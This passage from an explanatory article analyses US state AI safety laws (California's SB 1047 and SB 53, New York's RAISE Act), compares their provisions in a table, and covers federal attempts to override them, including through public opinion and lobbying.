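State safety laws were harder for the public to influence. California's SB 1047 had majority support in every poll except the one commissioned by the state's Chamber of Commerce, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Newsom couldn't run for a third term as governor, so California's voters had little power to punish him.

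A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a successor bill also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

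| Bill | Could it forbid a release? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest fines | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeats | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | No | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
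| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | Yes, on similar grounds | 72 hours | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | Rewritten before it took effect |
| RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul | No | 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In both states, the governor signed a bill only after the power to forbid a dangerous release had been dropped. That power was the strongest part of each bill and the closest to the formal review that 65% of likely voters supported in June 2026. Public opinion can't explain why California rejected SB 1047 and adopted SB 53, because a majority favoured regulation throughout. The content of the bill and the companies' response to it did change. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the industry fought it much less than it had fought SB 1047.

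Public support may still have helped to get some law passed. Newsom could have stopped at the veto, but he appointed a group of experts whose report shaped SB 53, and both he and Hochul presented the laws they signed as achievements. Broad support on an issue that most voters did not prioritize seems to have been enough to win a law but not to decide what was in it.

Hochul, who was running for re-election in 2026, moved towards the public on data centres by promising to make them pay more tax, GZERO Media reports. She sided more with the companies on the RAISE Act. Voters could see the effect of data centres on their electricity bills, but few were likely to notice that a clause about unreasonable risk had been removed from the act.

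### The attempts to override the states

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had opposed the override, as had a majority of the public in polls at the time. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, abandoned a compromise the day before the vote. Lobbying by states and a few senators' particular concerns explain the result better than the polls do, though public agreement made the vote easier for senators.

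Republican leaders tried late in 2025 to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and failed again. President Trump then signed an executive order that December. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told federal agencies to consider withholding some grants from states that kept them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much states fear losing money.

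The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state laws, which offers the industry something it wants in exchange for a rule most voters support. Leading the Future was still campaigning for a single set of national rules on election day. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in January 2027.

Democrats will then control both houses. The Massachusetts researchers argue in Talking Points Memo that the party has electoral reasons to make AI regulation part of its agenda. Evidence from the ballots suggests that its voters would reward a law on data centres and electricity prices first, and a law on testing models may have to be passed with it. Either law would need the signature of President Trump, who issued the order against the states, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
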